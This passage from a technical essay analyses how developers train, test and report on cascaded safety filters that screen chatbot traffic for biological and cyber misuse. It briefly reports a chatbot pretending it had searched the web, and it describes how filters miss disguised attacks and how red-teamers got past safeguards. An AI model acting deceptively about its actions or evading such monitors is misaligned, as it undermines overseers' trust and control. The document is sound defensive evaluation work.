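In the main simulation, both features lie between 0 and 1 and both true weights are 1. The insurer starts with weight estimates of 2 and 1. Since both estimates are positive, the riskiest claim is always the one with both features equal to 1, and an insurer that always investigates the riskiest claim never looks at any other kind. From the outcomes, the insurer can learn the sum of the weights, θ₁ + θ₂, but not the value of each weight.

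After enough investigations, the insurer knows that the sum is 2 rather than 3. It has no evidence about the difference between the weights, so it keeps its initial belief that θ₁ is larger by 1, and its estimates settle near 1.5 and 0.5. It would then estimate about an 82% chance of fraud for a claim with only the first feature and about 62% for a claim with only the second, when the true figure for both is 73%. More investigations of the same kind would never correct these errors.

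Revelas and colleagues propose randomly choosing which claims to investigate, with probabilities proportional to their estimated chance of fraud. In 50 simulated runs of 1,000 investigations, this method recovered the true weights. They conjecture that learning succeeds if the average of xxᵀ over the investigated claims, where x is a claim's feature vector, converges to an invertible matrix. Roughly, this means the investigated claims vary enough to separate the effects of the features. They have not proved this conjecture, or that their method always meets the condition.

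They did prove that if the insurer chooses claims based only on what it has already observed, it can update its estimates with the usual formula, as if it had chosen at random. So when learning fails, it is because the investigated claims don't contain the missing information, not because the formula is wrong.

The simulation is an extreme case, because the 100 riskiest real payments in a day will rarely have identical features. The stuck insurer also keeps investigating the right claims, because the one it believes riskiest is the riskiest. Its errors would harm it only if it had to rank the others, or if fraudsters changed their methods.

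Random selection in proportion to risk would also do little to find rare attacks. Suppose the developer in the example had 10,000 reviews to distribute by this rule and estimated risk only from the first filter's decision. Exchanges that the first filter cleared contain 12.7% of all attacks, so they would get 1,270 of the reviews, and reviewers would expect to find 0.17 attacks among them. The rule works in the simulations partly because one formula covers all claims, so the insurer also learns about safe claims by investigating risky ones. A new kind of attack may not follow the formula that fits the old ones.

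Researchers disagree about how many such checks to make. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought exploration unrealistic in card fraud, because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, agree that no company could realistically choose all its checks at random, but they consider reserving part of the daily 100 for exploration. They also describe adding training examples without any investigation, by drawing unlabelled payments at random and labelling them genuine. Fraud is so rare that few of these labels are wrong. In the example, 100,000 cleared exchanges labelled this way would include only about 13 attacks. These exchanges would give the first filter plenty of ordinary traffic to learn from, but would not help it catch the attacks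 it misses.

Online retailers often keep a control group, a fixed percentage of transactions that they always approve. Tax and colleagues note that this produces unbiased labels but means knowingly letting some fraud through. They suggest choosing the transactions more selectively, approving those where the expected loss is small or the model is very uncertain. A developer guarding against biological weapons could hardly let attacks through to get labels, but doesn't need to, because reviewers can read refused requests without answering them. Cleared exchanges have already gone through, so random checks of both take reviewers' time without exposing anyone to further risk.

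### Choosing hard examples on purpose

Viola and Jones, who introduced their face detector in 2001, deliberately trained each later stage on the false alarms of earlier ones. They took these false alarms from photographs known to contain no faces, so every label was correct, and they also trained each stage on a full set of faces. A developer who retrains on whatever reviewers happened to check can't be sure that the labels are correct or that the data includes a full set of the cases the filter should catch.

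The method concentrates training on the cases a stage will have to judge. In the example, training a second filter on escalated harmless exchanges gives it nineteen times as many look-alikes as training it on randomly chosen harmless exchanges, for the same labelling effort.

Training a second filter only on escalated exchanges also makes it dependent on the first. It has not learned to recognise the harmless traffic that the first filter clears, so its scores on that traffic could be almost anything. Suppose it would flag 1% of that traffic. Nobody would notice the error while the first filter was working, because those exchanges would never reach the second. If the first filter broke down and the developer sent all traffic to the second, the error would add about 9,600 false alarms to the usual 610.

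A routine update to the first filter can cause a milder version of the same failure. Tax and colleagues describe a shop with one fraud model at login and another at payment, where updating the login model changes which fraudsters reach the payment model.

Mixing easy examples back into the training data offers some protection. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested this on a guard model that the security company Sangfor runs in production. They called a training example hard if the current model got it wrong at least once in eight attempts or averaged 80% confidence or less. For requests that facilitate gambling, training on the new hard examples alone gave a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 8.8%. Adding some of the easy ones raised sensitivity to 99% and lowered the false-positive rate to 1.5%. On a second threat, sensitivity was 89%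 without the easy examples and 98% with them.

The hard-only sets were also smaller, which could account for some of the difference, but the mix of easy and hard examples mattered too. The successful gambling set kept half as many easy examples as hard ones on the side the old model handled well, and a quarter as many on the other. Reversing those proportions gave a slightly larger set and a false-positive rate of 8.0%. These experiments tested a single guard model rather than a cascade, but they suggest that a second filter should also train on some exchanges that the first one clears.

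### How missed cases come to light

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' remedy depends on delayed labels, which exist because fraud victims can spot the fraud on their bank statements. Even then, transactions that nobody reports are only assumed to be legitimate. The 2015 paper says investigators typically assume that customers will report missed frauds within the waiting period, but the 2017 paper acknowledges that cardholders overlook some.

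Doctors often discover missed disease too, but it takes longer. A cancer that a screening test misses may later cause symptoms that send the patient to a doctor. Other cases go undetected unless researchers look for them, as they did in the breast-screening trial with extra follow-up.

Complaints seldom reveal misuse of a chatbot. A user who got help with an attack has no reason to complain, and a later victim is unlikely to know that a chatbot was involved.

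| Missed case | Who may notice | Meaning of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | The cardholder, within days or weeks | Probably genuine |
| Disease | The patient, sometimes years later | Weak evidence of health |
| Misuse of an AI model | Usually nobody outside the company | Almost nothing |

A developer who copied the card companies' rule, and labelled every exchange harmless if nobody had complained after a month, could weaken the next filter. In the example, the pipeline misses 195 attacks, 174 of them disguised, and catches the other 126 disguised attacks. Even if reviewers labelled every refusal correctly, 58% of the disguised attacks would enter the training data as harmless, and the next filter would be trained to treat such exchanges as more likely safe than harmful.

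The closest substitute for delayed labels is a random audit of cleared traffic, like those used to estimate how many attacks were missed. An affordable audit provides thousands of correctly labelled harmless exchanges but hardly any attacks. The developer would have to get examples of missed attacks from hired testers or create synthetic ones.

### Guard models that learn from production

Sangfor's system combines several of these sources. Since April 2026 the company has updated its guard model mainly through an automated process that begins when a threat gets past the current version. Security staff collect new attack methods from customers' feedback, internal tests, recent papers and online forums. The company learns of missed categories of harmful content mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through. Unlike in most cases of misuse, a business between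 the user and the developer has its own reasons to read the traffic.

The system also searches for categories that nobody has reported. It measures how far each conversation is from its nearest neighbours in the training data, groups the most distant ones by topic, and sends staff any group with at least 30 conversations. This could reveal a common gap, but a dangerous request that only a few people make would never form a large enough group.

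After staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples related to it, and the system trains a new guard model on selected examples from this and earlier rounds. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. In two months, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation because it makes the training data harder for an attacker to corrupt.

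AdaptiveGuard retrains only when inputs look unusual. In a comparison with another system, it never adapted to two kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary and nothing triggered an update. Lattice, which uses a separate classifier to look for gaps, has a similar limit, because an attack that this classifier also misses never enters the training data.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a way to reduce that risk. A stronger language model judges production traffic without seeing the guardrail's decision, and reviewers check the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. Only that sample can catch attacks that both models missed, and where attacks are rare, the sample has to be as large as any other audit of cleared traffic.

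The developers use the resulting labels mainly to revise a written list of permitted and forbidden purposes, rather than to retrain the classifier. They test each change on different examples from the ones that suggested it, and keep all variants from one attack campaign in the same set. They also limit the number of examples from each source so that one persistent user can't dominate the sample.

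*Case as Judge* (2026) applies a similar separation to content moderation. Its filter compares new content with a library of past cases, and logged decisions stay out of the library until moderators have audited a sample of them. Twenty senior moderators labelled cases for the first library in five rounds, and a random tenth received a second, blind review. They accepted a batch only if agreement exceeded 95%. That standard is far too loose for traffic in which attacks are rare, though it may suit ordinary moderation, where violations are common.

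Anthropic's published work has not gone as far in this direction. Cunningham and colleagues list possible future improvements, including training data that better represents production traffic, automated attack testing, and artificial examples that teach a classifier where the boundary lies.

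## Testing single filters and whole pipelines

A retrained filter needs testing before it replaces the old one. Developers often test each filter in a cascade separately, and the resulting scores can't simply be combined. In its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published these results for its two filters against biological misuse:

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
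| What it looks for | Anything related to biology | Help with biological weapons or high-risk research |
| Test cases | Prompts and responses representing production traffic | Difficult cases, including attacks that an earlier version missed |
| Source of labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Sensitivity | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The product of the two sensitivities, 80%, does not measure the share of attacks that the cascade caught, because the 96.0% is the share of biology-related content that the topic classifier flagged, and most of that content is harmless. If attacks made up less than 4% of it, the classifier could have caught all of them or none and still scored 96.0%. OpenAI had also set the threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, so the score mainly shows that the threshold worked as intended.

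The 83.8% comes from cases that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and the topic classifier would escalate a different mix. In the example of one million exchanges, the second filter catches 98% of plain attacks and 70% of disguised ones. It would score 84% on a test set split evenly between the two, but it catches 92% of the attacks that the first filter escalates.

The topic classifier's precision is a better guide to production than the reasoning monitor's. The classifier's test set represented real traffic, so dividing its sensitivity by its precision gives a rough estimate of how much content it escalates, which is about 1.3 times the amount actually about biology. The reasoning monitor's precision depends on the share of harmful cases in its test set, and OpenAI did not publish that share. The monitor flagged 46% of the harmless cases if half the test set was harmful, but 5% if a tenth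 was.

### Scores for the whole cascade

In its preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead reported the sensitivity of both tiers working together:

| | Prompts | Responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 71.6% | 81.0% | 81.6% |

These scores already include any errors the tiers share, so using them doesn't require assuming that the tiers err independently. They also suggest how wrong that assumption could be. Suppose the overall score counts an attack as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the response, and all three scores cover the same attacks. If the two checks erred independently, they would both miss 28.4% × 19.0%, or 5.4%, of the cybersecurity attacks. The system actually missed 18.4%, so checking the prompts caught almost nothing that checking the responses missed. In biology, the two checks together missed 5.2% of attacks,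 four times the 1.3% that independence would predict.

OpenAI gave no precision or false-positive rate alongside these scores, and a system that flagged everything would score 100% in every column. The test cases were again deliberately difficult, combining borderline production traffic, conversations from the company's investigators and synthetic examples of rarer behaviour. The scores could show whether a later version catches more of the same cases, but they don't estimate the share of real attacks that the system stops. The rise from 83.8% in 2025 to 94.8% in 2026 doesn't measure progress either, because the first figure is for one filter and the second is for a whole cascade on a different test set.

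### Tests built from past failures

The attacks that a filter missed are useful to developers because rerunning them shows whether a repair worked and whether a later update has undone it. But they are a poor basis for comparing the old filter with a new one, because the old filter scores zero on them by construction.

If the example's second filter read all the traffic, it would miss 104 attacks, 14 of them plain and 90 disguised. Suppose a developer tests a new filter on those 104. The new filter has the same detection rates, 98% for plain attacks and 70% for disguised ones, but within each kind its errors are independent of the old filter's. It would catch about 77 of the 104, or 74%. The developer would see an improvement from 0% to 74%, although both filters catch 89.6% of all attacks.

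Even a worse filter would look like an improvement. One that caught 95% of plain attacks and 60% of disguised ones would have an overall sensitivity of only 84.5%, but would still catch 65% of the attacks the old filter missed. A filter can score well on this test by making different mistakes from the old one, even if it doesn't make fewer.

Adding the new filter's misses to the test set removes this advantage. In the first comparison, the new filter also misses 104 attacks, and the old filter catches about 77 of those, so the developer can see that each filter catches about 77 attacks that the other misses. But to find the new filter's misses, the developer has to run both filters on the same attacks, chosen without regard to either filter's results.

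A test set made from attacks that the old filter caught has the opposite bias. The old filter would score 100% on it, while the equally good new one would score 91%. Developers build this kind of test set when they take their labels from reviewed alerts. OpenAI chose some of the prompts for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity tests because a classifier had flagged them, and it used those tests to measure how the chatbot itself responded. If a developer used such prompts to test the classifier that flagged them, the classifier would look better than it was.

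OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show how much scores can depend on the choice of test. One test uses prompts from attacker models that OpenAI instructed to get past earlier GPT models. The company calls the earlier models' low scores on this test "expected" and warns that they don't represent performance on production traffic. The table compares the share of safe responses or refusals on this test and two others. The first three rows cover the chatbots without their filters, and the last row includes safeguards.

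| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts designed to get past earlier models, high-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Prompts designed to get past earlier models, severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Severe biology prompts from synthetic, red-team and production data | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Requests that the nonprofit SecureBio judged should be refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to about a tenth of the severe biology prompts in one test and more than nine-tenths in another. Astra did better on all the tests, so the improvement is probably real, but the rise from 5.8% to 97.3% is a poor measure of how much safer Astra is in ordinary use. Part of the SecureBio improvement may also come from greater caution, since the system allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

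Half of the prompts in the first test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to create training data. This helps show that Astra learned to do more than recognise particular attacks. The comparison with earlier models is still unfair, though, if the prompts were designed to defeat those models.

Tests built from past failures can get even the direction of a change wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well OpenAI's tests had predicted the behaviour of new chatbots after release. One test used production prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly in 7, about what chance would give. A test that replayed a random sample of ordinary conversations was correct in 12. The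 sample of 13 cases is small, and the study concerned chatbots rather than filters, but selecting past failures can bias a filter's test set in the same way.

The best attack that OpenAI's automated search found against GPT-5.6 initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. After OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, the same attack succeeded on none. The repair worked against that attack, but the 0% doesn't measure how hard it would be to find another.

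### Choosing a new second filter

A developer replacing the second filter might compare candidates only on escalated traffic. Reviewers have already labelled much of it, and it contains the cases the new filter will judge. However, the best candidate on this traffic may not be the best if the first filter changes.

Researchers often compare classifiers by AUROC, the chance that an attack scores higher than a harmless exchange. A filter that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Escalation can lower AUROC by removing the easiest comparisons, an effect statisticians call range restriction. For the same reason, entrance exams predict grades less well among admitted students than they would among all applicants.

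Suppose filter scores follow normal distributions with the same spread among attacks and harmless exchanges. The first filter again escalates 87.3% of attacks and 3.16% of harmless exchanges. Candidate A's average score is 3 standard deviations higher for attacks than for harmless exchanges, and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the first filter's within each class. Candidate B's difference is only 2.6 standard deviations, but its scores are independent of the first filter's within each class.

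| AUROC | All traffic | Escalated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.983 | 0.937 |
| Candidate B | 0.967 | 0.967 |

Candidate A loses much of its advantage because the first filter has already cleared many of the harmless exchanges that A would also score low. A's average score for the remaining harmless exchanges is 1.1 standard deviations higher than for all harmless exchanges. Its average score for attacks rises by only 0.1, so the gap between the two averages shrinks from 3 standard deviations to 2. B's scores don't change, so B ranks above A on escalated traffic.

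The right ranking depends on the filter's purpose, because B adds more to this first filter, while A would be better at screening all traffic. A developer would be wrong to use the escalated ranking to choose a filter that must also work when the first filter changes, or to compare A's 0.937 with another filter's score on general traffic.

AUROC can also hide the change that matters most in a cascade. If a filter only flags or clears, and ties count as half,

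AUROC = (1 + sensitivity − false-positive rate) / 2

The example's second filter has an AUROC of 0.947 on all traffic and 0.951 on escalated traffic. The score rises slightly because the escalated attacks are easier to detect, even though the false-positive rate on escalated traffic is thirteen times as high. If the first filter escalates only uncertain exchanges, the second filter's AUROC falls to 0.888. When attacks are rare, comparing candidate filters by their sensitivity at the false-positive rate the pipeline can tolerate is more useful than comparing their AUROC.

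Escalated traffic contains none of the attacks that the first filter missed, so testing on it can't show how the candidates would handle them. Suppose that candidate C catches 805 of the 873 escalated attacks in the example and would catch 91 of the other 127. Candidate D looks better on escalated traffic because it catches 815 of those attacks, but it would catch only 40 of the others. If the developer later loosened the first filter until every attack reached the second, C would catch 896 attacks and D would catch 855.

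A developer can avoid this by also running the candidates on a sample that includes exchanges the first filter clears. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with fine-tuned classifiers, they set each filter to flag the same share of WildChat, which avoids favouring a filter just because it flags more often. Their results don't show which filter would do best on Anthropic's escalated traffic, so a developer needs both comparisons.

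### Testing on live traffic

A shadow deployment runs the whole pipeline on real users' exchanges, in the proportions in which they occur. Anthropic's trial in December 2025 could therefore measure the share of traffic the probe escalated, the share the system would have refused, and the computation required. If reviewers also check the refusals, they can estimate precision and the false-positive rate. They still need to audit cleared exchanges to estimate how many attacks the system misses.

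The precision of a measured refusal rate depends on the number of refusals. At a rate of 0.05%, 100,000 exchanges would produce about 50 refusals, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 14% of its value. With a million exchanges, the standard error would fall to about 4.5%. Rates for particular topics or languages would be less certain.

A shadow deployment also can't show what users do after a refusal, because nobody receives one. Some would give up and others would rephrase their request, which would change the number of exchanges and the mix of cases. A gradual launch that refuses requests could measure this, but any mistakes would affect the first users included.

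### Replaying past traffic

Replay offers similar information before a new model or filter handles live traffic. Williams and colleagues developed a replay method for chatbots called deployment simulation. They take a random sample of past conversations without identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new chatbot write the next response. Automated graders then check these responses for misbehaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with those from the simulation.

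They tested the method on several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. The predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour differed by an average factor of 1.75. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the chatbot used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

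Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. Without the software differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for filters, because a developer who changes only the filters can run them on stored exchanges without generating new responses, which avoids much of the problem. Replacing the chatbot requires new responses, and a probe also requires the new model's activations.

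Replay was less useful when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared it with assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as under the previous model. Replay did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, it did better in 8. A developer making a small threshold change might therefore learn little from replay about behaviour that depends on users, but could still see exactly which stored exchanges get a different decision.

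Random samples also contain few serious failures. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees with GPT-6 Astra and found 34 cases of more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those counts are enough to show a difference between the models, but Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as in an audit of cleared traffic.

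Past traffic also cannot represent new kinds of use, and each simulation covers only one new response, so it does not show how the user would have reacted. OpenAI presents replay as an addition to its other checks and says in its announcement of the method that it still uses targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately attack the system.

### Attacking the whole system

Red-teaming can reveal weaknesses that ordinary traffic rarely triggers. It tests the chatbot's own refusals and all the filters together, so it requires no assumptions about how their errors combine. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking its production system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The company defined this as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

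One discovery is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If testers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. Even the improvement over Anthropic's oldest system in the comparison is uncertain. Testers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on that system. At the same rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in the 198,000 attempts on the newest system, and one or none about 12% of the time.

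These calculations probably understate the uncertainty. Testers refine the same attack over many attempts, so the attempts are not independent, and Anthropic changed its questions and payments between some trials. The results also depend on the testers' skill. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack on Anthropic's first cascade that obtained detailed answers to all the questions, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

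Red-team results can also apply to a different version from the one users get. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find an attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards that succeeded with every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then made several changes, but the institute could not check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

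Fixing the weaknesses that testers find makes a system safer but doesn't show how well it would resist new attacks. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that after OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities found in its 2025 system, it was unclear how hard others would be to find. For the final release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI promised continuous automated attack testing and said it would reproduce, fix and retest reported weaknesses.

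Attackers adapt to the pipeline that a developer deploys, so estimates of missed attacks can go out of date even if the filters stay the same. The methods therefore complement each other:

| Method | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult test set | Whether a new version handles the same cases better, if the set favours neither version | The share of real attacks stopped |
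| Shadow deployment | Escalation, refusal and computing costs; false alarms if reviewers check them | Missed attacks without an audit; users' reactions to refusals |
| Replay | Changes in those rates before release | Very rare failures and new kinds of use |
| Red-teaming | Whether determined testers can find serious weaknesses, and how much effort they need | False alarms on ordinary traffic; how often real attacks succeed |

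### What developers should report

Outsiders can rarely make these measurements because, as OpenAI points out, real conversations are private and companies usually cannot share them. Public conversations are only a partial substitute. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat instead of recent OpenAI traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The results still predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons.

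OpenAI leaves some details out of its public cards because they could help attackers. Developers can keep exact thresholds and examples of successful attacks private and still publish enough for readers to interpret their results. At a minimum, they should report:

- **The routing rule and the share of traffic escalated.** These determine which cases reach the second filter and limit how much more common attacks can become among them.
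- **What each filter looks for, and how the developer chose and labelled its test cases.** Readers need this to avoid combining scores for different tasks. The developer should also say what share of the cases came from an earlier version's misses.
- **The second filter's sensitivity and false-positive rate on escalated traffic.** Results on general traffic can be far too optimistic. Separate rates for look-alikes and ordinary exchanges would show how much depends on the mix.
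- **The whole pipeline's sensitivity and false-positive rate on the same labelled exchanges.** The filters may share errors, so readers can't calculate these from separate scores.
- **The refusal rate in production and the share of checked refusals that were mistakes.** The refusal rate alone does not separate false alarms from attacks that the system stopped.
- **The number of cleared exchanges that reviewers checked at random, and the number of attacks they found.** Without these counts, a reported sensitivity may leave out every attack that the filters missed. The counts also allow readers to calculate a margin of error.
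- **The hours and attempts spent on red-teaming, the weaknesses found, and the testers' access.** Finding one weakness means something different after ten hours than after 1,736. The developer should also state whether anyone searched for new weaknesses after the repairs.
- **The versions tested and the dates of the tests.** A change to the chatbot, either filter or a threshold can make earlier results inapplicable, and so can a change in traffic.
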